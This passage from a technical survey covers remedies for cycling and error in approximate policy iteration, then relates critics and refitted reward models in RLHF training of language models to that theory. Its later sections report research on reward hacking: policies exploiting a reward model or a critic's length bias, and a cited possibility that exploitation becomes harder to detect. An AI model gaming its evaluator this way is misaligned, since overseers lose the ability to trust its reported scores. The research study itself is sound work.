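The gain is proportional to α and the possible loss to α², so the gain is larger when α is small enough. The best α is (1 − γ)G/(γDS), capped at 1. When this value is below 1, the guaranteed improvement is G²/(2γDS).

Kakade and Langford's step size uses worst-case limits in place of D and S. Safe policy iteration instead measures D and S for the actual policies, which allows longer steps with the same kind of guarantee. Pirotta and colleagues introduced the method in 2013, and Metelli and colleagues developed it further in 2021.

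In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in state 1 with the policy of leaving, and the evaluation is exact. The measured quantities give α = 0.056, whereas setting D to its maximum of 2 and S to its maximum of 10 would give 0.003. Even the larger step raises the value of state 1 only from 0 to 0.30, and the bound guarantees an increase of only 0.14. Each further round adds 5.6 percentage points to the probability of trying to stay, so safe policy iteration takes 18 rounds to reach the policy that exact greedy improvement reaches in one.

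Changing the policy slowly does not help if g has the wrong sign. Suppose the agent already follows the good policy, but the bootstrapped evaluator overrates state 2. Leaving then looks better, so each round lowers the probability of trying to stay by 5.6 percentage points. After seven rounds, that probability alternates between 67% and 61%, and the true value of state 1 has fallen from 9.81 to between 4.5 and 5.1.

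In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out that the theory behind both methods requires accurate values for essentially every state and action. They also cite evidence from Metelli and colleagues that ordinary policy iteration often learns quickly but can stall or oscillate, whereas the cautious methods reach better policies in some problems. TRPO and PPO, two of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, derive from conservative policy iteration but estimate values with neural networks, for which the original guarantee often fails.

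### Looping through recent policies

Scherrer and Lesner keep the greedy step but have the agent cycle through the last m policies instead of following only the newest. The agent takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before that, and so on, returning to the newest after m actions. Each round evaluates this cycle, takes a greedy step on the resulting value function, adds the new policy and drops the oldest.

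The ordinary long-run bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the new policy can repeat its error at every step. In a loop of m policies, it can repeat the error only once every m steps, which changes the recurrence as follows.

1. As before, taking the new policy's action once and then following the old loop leaves a loss of at most γd + 2γε, where d is the old loop's loss.
2. The new loop takes the same actions as this plan for the first m steps. They then part, because the old loop still contains the policy that the new one has dropped.
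3. From that point on, the new loop can be worse by at most 2γε(1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + …) = 2γε/(1 − γᵐ). This loss lies m steps ahead, so it counts γᵐ times as much.

Adding these up gives a new loss of at most γd + 2γε/(1 − γᵐ). In the long run the loss is therefore at most 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)), which is the ordinary bound times (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵐ). The table gives the result for γ = 0.99.

| Policies in the loop | Bound on long-run loss |
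|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary policy iteration) | 19,800ε |
| 10 | about 2,070ε |
| 100 | about 312ε |
| no limit | approaches 198ε |

A loop of about 1/(1 − γ) policies gives most of the benefit. A loop of m policies requires memory for all m of them and a counter that tracks the agent's position in the loop.

Approximate value iteration can keep the same computation and change only its final output, to a loop over all its policies. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2018) proves that this loop loses at most γε/(1 − γ) in the long run, where ε is the spread between the highest and lowest error. Surprisingly, this guarantee is slightly better than the corresponding one for estimating the value of a single fixed policy, which is ε/(1 − γ).

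The chain of states from the discussion of error bounds shows how looping through policies can help. On that chain, value iteration can produce the same sequence of policies, each of which gets stuck in a different state. After nine rounds with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the newest policy stays in state 10 forever and loses 110.3. An agent that loops through all ten policies stays in state 10 for only one step before the next policy moves it on, and it reaches state 1 before the loop starts again. It loses 11.0.

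Running ordinary policy iteration and then looping through its policies isn't enough. In the two-state cycle, if the loop alternates between staying and leaving, the agent is in state 2 almost every time the loop uses the staying policy. Starting from state 1, the loop is worth about 1 if it begins with staying and 0 if it begins with leaving, compared with 9.81 for staying alone. In the theorem, the evaluator assesses the loop itself, which avoids this mismatch in principle, but the theorem still requires a small ε in every state.

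Even without errors, a new loop need not be better than the old one. The proof only shows that it is at least as good as the old loop rotated to start with its oldest policy. Scherrer and Lesner also analyse a version that keeps every policy from the start. Its bound includes an extra term that shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.99 and values of up to 100, this term is still about 656 after 500 rounds, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

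### An evaluator that only underestimates

Reliable Policy Iteration, the method that Eshwar and colleagues propose, keeps the full greedy step and replaces the evaluation. In round k, the evaluator considers only estimates f that it can represent and that meet two constraints for every state and action:

Tf ≥ f ≥ fₖ,

where fₖ is the previous estimate and T again takes one step under the current policy. Among these, it picks the f that is farthest from fₖ.

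The left-hand constraint makes f a lower bound on the true values, by the same chain of inequalities as in the proof for exact policy iteration. Every permitted f therefore lies between the old estimate and the true values, so it makes sense to move as far as possible from the old estimate. If the method measures distance by a weighted sum of absolute differences, the permitted f farthest from the old estimate is also the closest to the true values. With a separate parameter for every state and action, the method reduces to exact policy iteration.

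The greedy step preserves the constraint because the new policy takes the actions with the highest estimated value. This gives T′f ≥ Tf ≥ f, so f is also a lower bound on the new policy's true values. The estimates therefore never fall, and no later policy can be worth less than the current estimate in any state. This holds for both linear evaluators and neural networks, as long as the evaluator solves the constrained problem exactly.

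The starting estimate must satisfy the constraint too. Subtracting a constant c from every estimate raises Tf − f by (1 − γ)c, so if the features include a constant, a large enough c always satisfies the constraint.

#### Where the lower bound helps and where it doesn't

Applying the same construction to state values ends the two-state cycle. State 2 leads to state 1 without a reward, so the constraint there is 0.9w ≥ 2w, which holds only if w ≤ 0. The highest permitted estimate is therefore w = 0 under either policy. Staying then looks better by 0.99, its immediate reward, so the process settles on the optimal policy, although it estimates that policy's value as 0 instead of 9.81.

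Eshwar and colleagues also bound the final policy's loss by the largest remaining gap between Tf and f, divided by 1 − γ. In this problem the bound is 9.9, which is more than any policy can lose. They prove that the gap eventually closes for at least one state and action if the evaluator can still raise its estimates slightly, but the gap can remain large everywhere else.

Young and Sutton's worst-case example shows that the true return can still fall. The left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, and the right path gives −1 and then 3. The value shared by C and D is at most −1 because D's value is −1, so the value shared by B and E is at most 1 + (−1) = 0. Both are valid lower bounds, but they make the left path look better. If the process starts on the right path, the estimate for A rises from −1 to 0 while the true return falls from 2 to 0. The theorem assumes discounting, but the argument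 also works here because every episode ends.

Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can stagnate when no permitted estimate is higher than the current one, and they describe this as the tradeoff for preventing harmful updates. The example shows that the constraint does not prevent all harmful updates. It prevents only those that would take the true value below the current lower bound, which may be far below the policy's current true value.

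#### The conservative variant

Conservative Reliable Policy Iteration uses the same evaluation but mixes in only a share α of the greedy policy. It chooses α much as safe policy iteration does, with the lower bound f in place of the true values. This guarantees that the new policy's true return exceeds the average of f over the starting states by at least a computable amount. The true return can still fall by as much as f underestimated the old policy's return, because the guarantee is relative to f.

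There is also a convergence rate if the evaluator can always get within ε of the true values from below and every policy gives at least a share Δ of its visits to each state and action that the optimal policy uses. The bound on the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/k over k rounds, down to a level that depends on ε. But the constants are so large that, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the shrinking part of the bound stays above 10, the largest possible loss, for the first 29 million rounds.

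### How Reliable Policy Iteration performs in tests

Eshwar and colleagues compared Reliable Policy Iteration and its conservative variant with conservative policy iteration, safe policy iteration and AMPI-Q, a method between value iteration and policy iteration. The first test was an inventory problem. A shop holds up to 49 items, pays 5 for each item it orders, sells at 10 and pays 1 for each item left over. The 50 stock levels and 50 order sizes give 2,500 values, which the evaluator approximated with 75 random features. Over 100 runs, Reliable Policy Iteration had the best average final return and learned fastest. The conservative variant varied more from run to run and sometimes did better.

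In this test, conservative and safe policy iteration often estimated the true returns very closely but produced worse policies. This fits the earlier examples in which more accurate evaluation led to the wrong action.

The second test was a chain of 50 states in which the agent moves left or right, goes the wrong way 10% of the time, and earns a reward only on entering either of two states. Reliable Policy Iteration again had the highest average, the conservative variant was close behind, and conservative policy iteration did poorly because it learned slowly. This test provides less evidence about coarse evaluators, because the evaluator had 90 features for 100 state–action pairs and could represent almost any value function. Eshwar and colleagues tried ten random sets of features and reported each algorithm on the best-performing set, with 25 runs.

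For simulated robots, the idea was added to DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The table gives final performance over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Robot task | DDPG | DDPG with the new critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

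The gain on Walker2d is large compared with the variation between runs, but on Ant the standard deviation with the new critic is almost three times the gain. On a fifth task, Swimmer, the two methods performed similarly.

The guarantees don't extend to these results. The robot version drops the requirement that estimates never fall, and replaces the other constraint with a penalty for estimates above their targets. It adjusts the penalty so that about 75% of sampled estimates meet the constraint, but the theorem holds only if all of them do. The critic's estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, whereas ordinary DDPG often overestimated. The improvement may therefore come from less overestimation rather than from the monotone lower bound.

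Enforcing the constraints exactly requires the transition probabilities and two inequalities for every state-action pair. That is feasible for 2,500 such pairs, but not for Tetris.

### A comparison of improvement steps under noise

In the most recent comparison, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) kept the evaluation fixed and varied only the improvement step. They ran policy iteration on 20 randomly generated mazes with 25 states and five actions, using 100 random seeds for each. In every round they computed the exact action values and added random noise. The amount of noise differed between states and actions and slowly declined over the run.

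They tested these improvement steps:

- the ordinary greedy step;
- a version of conservative policy iteration with the step size from Pirotta and colleagues;
- a regularised step, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(advantage/η), where the advantage is the action's estimated gain over the policy's average;
- pessimistic versions of the greedy and regularised steps, which first subtract a multiple of the noise's standard deviation from each value;
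- a new step that adjusts the regularised one separately for each action.

The new step multiplies an action's probability by

exp(advantage × τ²/((τ² + σ²)β)),

where σ² is the variance of the error in that advantage, and τ² and β are settings. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With the settings from the experiment (τ = 0.17 and β = 0.07), an estimated advantage of 0.1 multiplies the action's weight by 2.9 if the variance is 0.01, but by only 1.01 if the variance is 5. Unreliable estimates therefore hardly change the policy in either direction. A pessimistic step, by contrast, actively moves the policy away from uncertain actions.

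After 40 rounds, the new step had the highest average return, and its lead grew with the noise. Pessimism didn't help. When Oren and colleagues replaced the exact evaluation with a single bootstrapped update per round, the new step still had the highest average return, but its lead was smaller and no longer grew with the noise.

The conditions of the main test favoured the new step because the noise matched the derivation's assumptions. It had zero mean and was independent in every round, and its exact variance was known. Oren and colleagues also tuned every method on the same 20 mazes they used for the final comparison. Their convergence theorem for finite-horizon problems likewise assumes independent noise with known variances that shrink to zero.

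The cycles in constructed examples come from systematic errors. The evaluator in the two-state example makes the same error every time it assesses the same policy, so its errors don't cancel over many small steps as independent errors tend to. If all variances are equal and small steps are the only protection, the process drifts to the same poor mixture as conservative policy iteration. Avoiding this would require a high uncertainty estimate for the value of state 2, which repeated evaluations would not provide because their results would not vary there.

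Oren and colleagues also tested the step in larger problems where the variance has to be estimated. In 9 × 9 Go, using it in place of the regularised step in the search algorithm Gumbel AlphaZero raised the average rating over five training runs by 108 Elo points, and by 277 when they added a network that predicts action values. They also tried four robot tasks with a fixed set of recorded data. The score rose from 17 to 40 on Ant and from 79 to 85 on Walker2d, and changed little on the other two. These results support weighting estimates by their reliability, but the experiments compared final performance and didn't test whether any policy was cycling.

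### The remedies compared

The table includes the softened greedy steps of Perkins and Precup. As before, ε is the largest evaluation error over all states.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation with fixed weights | The process stops, with a loss of at most 2γε/(1 − γ) | The weights don't follow the policy | Coarse estimates; the final policy can be the worse one |
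| Softened greedy steps | Convergence to one policy from every start | Linear evaluator; a response to values below an unknown threshold | The final policy may be close to random |
| Conservative and safe policy iteration | The true return rises at each step | Accurate values for essentially all states and actions | Many small steps |
| Looping over m policies | Long-run loss of at most 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)) | Evaluation of the whole loop, with error at most ε everywhere | Memory for m policies; a new loop can be worse than the last |
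| Reliable Policy Iteration | A lower bound on true values that never falls | Constraints that hold for every state and action; a valid starting estimate | Needs a model; can stagnate or move to a worse policy |
| Conservative Reliable Policy Iteration | A computable minimum for the new policy's return | The same, plus the current policy's visit frequencies | The same, with smaller policy changes |
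| Steps weighted by reliability | Convergence to the optimum as the noise vanishes | Finite horizon; independent, unbiased noise with known variances | Needs variance estimates; no protection against repeatable errors |

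## When does training a language model against a learned evaluator resemble approximate policy iteration?

A language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Developers first train the model to predict text, then often improve it by reinforcement learning, using a learned evaluator to score what it writes. This later stage can contain two loops that resemble approximate policy iteration. In one, a critic forecasts the final score of an unfinished answer. The other uses a reward model, which scores finished answers. Developers refit the reward model to the language model's latest output, then train the language model against it again.

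The same system can use both evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists four models in RLHF with PPO: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference copy of the policy, and the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic predicts the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the reference. Even a perfect critic would therefore reproduce the reward model's errors.

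### A critic that forecasts the final score

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a verifier gives each finished answer a score between 0 and 1, with no earlier reward and no discounting. The value V(s) of a partial answer s is the expected final score if the current policy completes it. Adding a token a to s always produces the same longer text, so Q(s, a) is the value of that text.

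Fitting the critic is the policy evaluation step, and raising the probability of tokens with higher estimated advantages is the policy improvement step. How closely the training resembles approximate policy iteration depends on the parameter λ, which is between 0 and 1.

- At λ = 1, the advantage of a token is the actual final score minus V(s). An error in V(s) shifts the result equally for every possible next token, so it doesn't change the expected direction of the update.
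- At λ = 0, the advantage is the critic's value after the token minus its value before. The critic's estimate replaces the outcome, and an error can make the wrong token look better.

Wen and colleagues put the usual setting of λ for training on human feedback at about 0.95. The weight of the final score is λ raised to the number of tokens still to come, so for a token with 100 more to follow, the weight is 0.6% and nearly all of the signal comes from the critic.

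Their own method sets λ to 0 for a problem once the critic has passed an accuracy test on it. The language model writes several continuations of a partial answer, each up to 10,000 tokens long, and the critic scores the point each one reaches. Training then favours the continuations that score above the group's average. On olympiad proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way exceeded the best score of GRPO, a standard method without a critic, while using 40% as much computation to generate text. Runs without the accuracy test stopped improving early. Once the critic passes the test on a problem, its targets are mostly averages of its own estimates, so the method still completes the answers for about a quarter of these problems to check the critic against real scores.

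*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a method that resembles approximate policy iteration even more closely. It alternates one policy update with a few critic updates, each using fresh output from the updated policy. The critic updates train only a small part of the critic, on top of a frozen network. As in the earlier cycles, the evaluator can adapt only partly and its training data change with the policy, but these features alone don't make the method cycle.

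*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses its method as policy iteration. A critic writes a critique of each action, the same language model uses the critique to revise the action, and training makes the revised action more likely. The paper proves convergence to an optimal policy if the critic ranks actions correctly and the revision is never worse than the original. The second condition is too weak as stated, because a revision that changes nothing would satisfy it. The revision must also find a better action whenever one exists. The first condition excludes the errors that cause the earlier counterexamples.

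In a game of 20 questions, a model with 7 billion parameters won 26% of games after this training, compared with 18% after GRPO. But when training continued long enough, performance degraded until scores reached zero in every run, with no evidence of a cycle. Hong and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which the network that serves as both policy and critic gradually stops following the instructions for both roles. Penalising departures from the original network prevented the collapse.

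### A reward model that follows the policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the second loop. Each round has three steps.

1. The latest language model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one. (In the experiments, a larger reward model stands in for the people.)
2. Developers fit a reward model R so that the probability of preferring answer y₀ to answer y₁ is 1/(1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀))).
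3. They train the language model to maximise R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it.

The first two steps correspond to evaluation and the third to improvement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) gives the usual reason for repeating them, which is that training moves the language model away from the answers the reward model was trained on, so its scores become less accurate. Refitting the reward model helps, but it also changes the objective between rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward function.

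*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method with the same structure as approximate policy iteration, used to train a model that answers questions in WeChat Search. The evaluator writes a weighted checklist for each set of answers from the current policy. Each round first adapts the evaluator and then trains the policy on its scores. The evaluator is rewarded for criteria that some answers pass and others fail. Reversing every judgement would leave this reward unchanged but reverse every preference between answers, so the evaluator is also trained on answers with a known ranking. *ARCO* (2026) shortens each round to a single batch, which is used to update both the policy and the evaluator.

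### A fixed target and a single step

Even a perfect critic becomes inaccurate when the policy changes, because the value of a partial answer depends on which policy will complete it. A perfect reward model would stay accurate, because what people want from an answer doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. With such a model, one round would be enough, and further rounds are useful only because real reward models have errors. Old preference labels also remain valid, so developers can pool them, but a critic trained on old scores for completed answers learns how an earlier policy would have continued.

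A critic's estimate for a *finished* answer doesn't depend on the policy either. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a critic and used it as the only reward. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose to 29.2%, compared with 25.0% when training with the real verifier. It then declined as the policy exploited the critic's remaining bias about answer length. Correcting the score for length and then reducing it to pass or fail kept training stable, but accuracy peaked at a lower level. A frozen evaluator can thus cause a decline, but it can't produce the cycles described earlier, because those need the evaluation to change with the policy.

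*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole answer as one action, so each prompt is a one-step problem and the classical long-run error bound doesn't apply. Instead, if every estimated score is within ε of the true reward, the answer with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best answer. This holds in every round because the reward for an answer doesn't depend on earlier policies.

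When a critic scores partial answers, errors can again add up over many steps, with the number of steps in the answer replacing 1/(1 − γ). A greedy choice can lose 2ε at every step except the last, where the real score is available. For an answer of 50,000 tokens, the limit on Wen and colleagues' full answers, the total loss can reach almost 100,000ε if each token is a step, but only 8ε if the steps are five chunks of 10,000 tokens. Their updates aren't fully greedy, but this comparison fits their finding that performance levelled off earlier with chunks of 2,000 tokens.

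### Two answers and one weight

In a hypothetical example, a language model can give answer A, with a true reward of 1, or answer B, with a true reward of −1. Each answer has one feature, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The evaluator multiplies this feature by a single weight w, so it scores A as w and B as 2w. It scores B higher whenever w is positive.

Suppose each round fits w to the true rewards of the latest answers. If the policy always gives A, the fit is w = 1, and B appears to be worth 2. If it always gives B, the fit is w = −0.5, so A appears to be worth −0.5 and B −1. The greedy policy therefore alternates between A and B forever, even though each fit matches the true reward of every answer in its data.

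Pooling all past data changes this. After a answers of type A and b of type B, the least-squares weight is

w = (a − 2b)/(a + 4b).

The policy switches to B when there are more than two As for each B, and to A when there are fewer. The policy keeps switching as the weight tends to 0, which is called chattering. It chooses A two-thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 1/3.

A softer policy can stop the switching. If a share p of the current answers are B, the fitted weight is w = (1 − 3p)/(1 + 3p), and a softmax policy with temperature τ then chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w/τ)). The process settles at about 46% B when τ = 1, but still cycles when τ = 0.1.

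The penalty in the reward-model loop acts as a temperature. The policy that maximises the penalised score gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). If the reference gives A and B equal probability, this is a softmax policy with τ = β. Developers can also reset the reference to the latest policy after each round, so that each round multiplies the odds of B by exp(w/β). With β = 1, this process settles only where w = 0.

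| Training data and policy | Share of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Latest answers, greedy | alternates between 0 and 100% | 0 |
| All past answers, greedy | one-third of rounds | 0.33 |
| Latest answers, temperature 1 | settles at 46% | 0.08 |
| Latest answers, temperature 0.1 | alternates between 0.7% and almost 100% | about 0 |
| Latest answers, reference reset each round | settles at 33% | 0.33 |
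| One parameter per answer, greedy | 0 after at most one trial | 1 |

Choosing at random would earn 0, so settling at temperature 1 gains very little. Lowering the temperature raises the reward, but only to 0.18 by the time the cycle starts, at a temperature of about 0.29. Training can even lower the reward if the reference model is already good. A reference that chooses A 90% of the time earns 0.8, but training against the evaluator with β = 1 settles at choosing B 14% of the time, which earns 0.72.

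With one parameter per answer, trying B can no longer change the score of A. The policy may try B once if the initial estimate for B is too high, but it then returns to A and stays there, as long as the estimate for B persists through rounds without new data about B.

Now suppose that B has a true reward of 0.5 instead of −1, so A is still better. Fitting A gives w = 1 and fitting B gives w = 0.25. B looks better either way, so the process settles on it. Pooling the data doesn't help, because every mixture of the two answers also gives a positive weight, and softer steps still move the policy towards B. This is a one-step version of Young and Sutton's worst-case example.

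Both versions depend on separate scores for each answer. A direct comparison would show that people prefer A, which makes w negative and gives the right choice. Comparisons can still mislead a limited evaluator if they cover too narrow a range. If answers of medium length are best, comparisons among short answers favour the longer one, while comparisons among long answers favour the shorter one. An evaluator with a single weight on length would then move a greedy policy from one extreme of length to the other.

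### How small are the steps in practice?

Language-model training changes the policy gradually, so it resembles the cautious methods more than greedy iteration. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, trace PPO and GRPO to conservative policy iteration. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) also uses that term for optimising each new policy relative to the previous one.

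The original guarantee requires very small steps. Samanta and colleagues give a version for problems with H steps and rewards of at most R. In this version, the best share of the greedy policy in the mixture is G/(H²R), where G is the greedy policy's average advantage per step. For a solution with ten reasoning steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an average advantage of 0.05, the best share is 0.0005 and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.0001.

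A penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't necessarily keep the trained policy close to it. Wolf and colleagues use β = 0.0001. At the optimum of that objective, a difference of 0.001 in estimated reward would multiply the odds between two answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy would be nearly greedy. The limited number of small updates in each round therefore probably does more than the penalty to keep the trained policy from becoming nearly greedy.

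Small steps can also fail when the evaluator is exact. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and the policy gives them with probabilities of 15%, 70% and 15%. An exact gradient step on a softmax policy raises the second answer's logit more than three times as much as the best answer's, because the policy gives the second answer much more often. The step raises the average reward but lowers the probability of the best answer.

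Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can make the best answer exponentially rare. Training then almost stops, because the policy hardly ever produces the answer it needs to learn from. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the collapse. Resetting the reference prevents the collapse in their analysis, which uses the true reward. In the two-answer example, where the evaluator is wrong, resetting still leaves B at one-third.

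### Which results carry over?

| Earlier result | Critic that replaces the outcome | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A limited evaluator that follows the policy's data can cause cycles | yes | yes |
| The process can settle on a worse policy with no error on its own data | yes | yes |
| Bootstrapping can create false opportunities | yes, if the critic learns from its own estimates | no, if the labels come from people or a verifier |
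| Long-run loss can reach 2γε/(1 − γ)² | no, the bound depends on the number of steps | no, the limit is 2ε for a greedy choice |

The failures in the counterexamples could also occur in language-model training, but the counterexamples don't show that they will. The proof that a run must repeat itself doesn't apply, because language-model training uses fresh random samples and stops each optimisation early. Large evaluators could also easily represent the two answers in the illustration, although they can still misjudge answers that the current policy rarely produces.

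Refitting the evaluator can also fail without causing a cycle. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the policy and evaluator adapt to each other until they reach a stable state in which the policy's exploitation of the evaluator is harder to detect.

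## What happens when policy and evaluator are retrained in rounds?

Wolf and colleagues ran the reward-model loop for four rounds and tracked the true reward, defined as the score from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained in each round had 70 or 160 million. Each round used comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

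### Less exploitation, but not from every starting point

In the first round, the policy degraded. Training kept maximising the reward model's score, but the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, and it dropped below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues compute this divergence as the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers y. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, 200 nats means the policy makes each token about 2.2 times as probable as before, on a geometric average. With β = 0.0001, the penalty for moving that far is only 0.02, so it did little to prevent the collapse.

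Later rounds reduced exploitation of the reward model. When each round restarted from the original policy, the true reward stayed positive at distances where it had collapsed in the first round. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

Wolf and colleagues plot the true rewards as curves, and the table gives the outcomes they describe.

| Choice | Option | Outcome |
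|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | all rounds pooled | highest true reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| | a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant | slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | latest round only | well above the first round, but below pooling |
| Reward model | latest only | about as good as the combinations below, with small reward models |
| | average score of all rounds' models | no significant gain with small models; close to pooled data with larger ones |
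| | lowest score of all rounds' models | close to pooled data by round four with larger models |
| | one model with averaged parameters | a difference only at moderate distances |
| Starting policy | original policy | most robust |
| | partway between the last round's start and its result | improves steadily but stays below the original start |
| | latest policy | collapses again in round two; at or below zero in rounds three and four |

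The data options help to separate two possible reasons for the improvement: comparing answers from an already optimised policy, and having more data. In round four, a reward model that uses only the latest comparisons has no more data than the one in round one, but it prevents the collapse, so the newer comparisons help in themselves. Sampling from all rounds adds variety without adding data, but helped only slightly. Pooling also quadruples the data by round four, which probably explains most of its advantage. Wolf and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that more data reduces exploitation.

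Whether an early mistake was permanent depended on which policy each round started from. The same sampled data gave improvement in every round when training restarted from the original policy, but not when it continued from the latest one. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Starting partway back toward the original policy helped on average but did not rescue the seeds that had collapsed badly. Their claim that the final round beat earlier rounds for every method doesn't fit the runs that continued from the latest policy.

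Whether these scores are positive or negative has no absolute meaning, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between answers. The drop within a run and the ranking of methods are more informative.

### Did the rounds form a cycle?

Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated rounds produce a recurring cycle of exploitation, but they do not measure one. They track the true reward, the reward model's score and the difference between the distributions of the two, none of which shows whether a policy resembles one from two rounds earlier. Comparing the distributions can also miss a reversed ranking, because two models that rank all answers in opposite orders can still produce the same distribution of scores.

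The configuration most similar to the alternating two-answer example uses only the latest comparisons and restarts the policy each round. If it had alternated between good and bad policies, the true reward should have gone up and down between rounds. The reported improvement is therefore evidence against a large cycle of that kind. However, this is the one configuration with only four seeds, and a two-policy cycle could repeat only twice in four rounds. Alternation between equally good policies, such as one with short answers and one with long answers, would not affect the score.

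Wolf and colleagues also explain why convergence isn't guaranteed. They call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons on that policy's answers and refitting gives the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution of answers changes little when the reward model changes. The last condition plays the same role as the weak response to value estimates in Perkins and Precup's theorem. PPO generally violates this condition because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. Neural networks also usually violate the convexity condition.

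A stable reward model can still lead to a bad policy, as in the version of the two-answer example where the policy settles on the worse answer.

### Critics that misjudge unfinished reasoning

The clearest evidence that evaluator error causes degradation in language models comes from work on critics. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems with long chains of thought, the reasoning steps written before the final answer. A program scored each final answer 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. With ordinary PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy on held-out problems fell.

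The checking program did not reward answers for being short, so the researchers looked at the critic. Developers often initialise a critic as a copy of a reward model, because both score text. But a reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tends to score an unfinished answer lower the more incomplete it is. The critic's estimates therefore rise as an answer gets longer, even if the reasoning makes no progress.

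PPO estimates a token's advantage by adding up the later changes in value, with a weight of λˡ for the change l tokens ahead. If the critic's estimate rises by c with every token, the advantage of a token far from the end is about

c(1 + λ + λ² + …) = c/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.95, this false credit is 20c, whether the final answer is right or wrong. Tokens near the end get less of it because fewer increases follow them. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in the measured advantages and argue that it favours early tokens and so shortens the answers.

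They then corrected the critic before training the policy. They kept the original policy fixed while it generated answers, and trained the critic to predict the answers' actual final scores. After this value pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed in length. This is stronger causal evidence than the reversed ranking in Kumar and colleagues' auction experiment, because here they changed the critic and observed the effect on the policy.

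The full method, VC-PPO, also uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic uses λ = 1, so it learns from final scores alone, without bootstrapping, while the policy's λ can be lower to reduce noise. The table gives the average percentage of American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems solved with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | Problems solved |
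|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO, without a critic | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

Once the critic was reasonably accurate, giving it some influence over the policy worked better than relying on final scores alone. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

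Their theoretical claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy update is too strong. Their derivation removes the estimate for the current state, which is harmless, but later estimates remain in the update whenever the policy's λ is below 1. Errors in those estimates can change the update's direction, as the collapse in length shows.

*VAPO* (2025) combines the same two corrections with five other changes. On the 2024 AIME, ordinary PPO solved 5% of problems and the full method solved 60%. Removing value pretraining lowered the score to 11% and brought the collapse back, and removing the separate λ values lowered it to 33%. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60% to 61%.

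Another of the changes sets the policy's λ according to the answer's length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05L).

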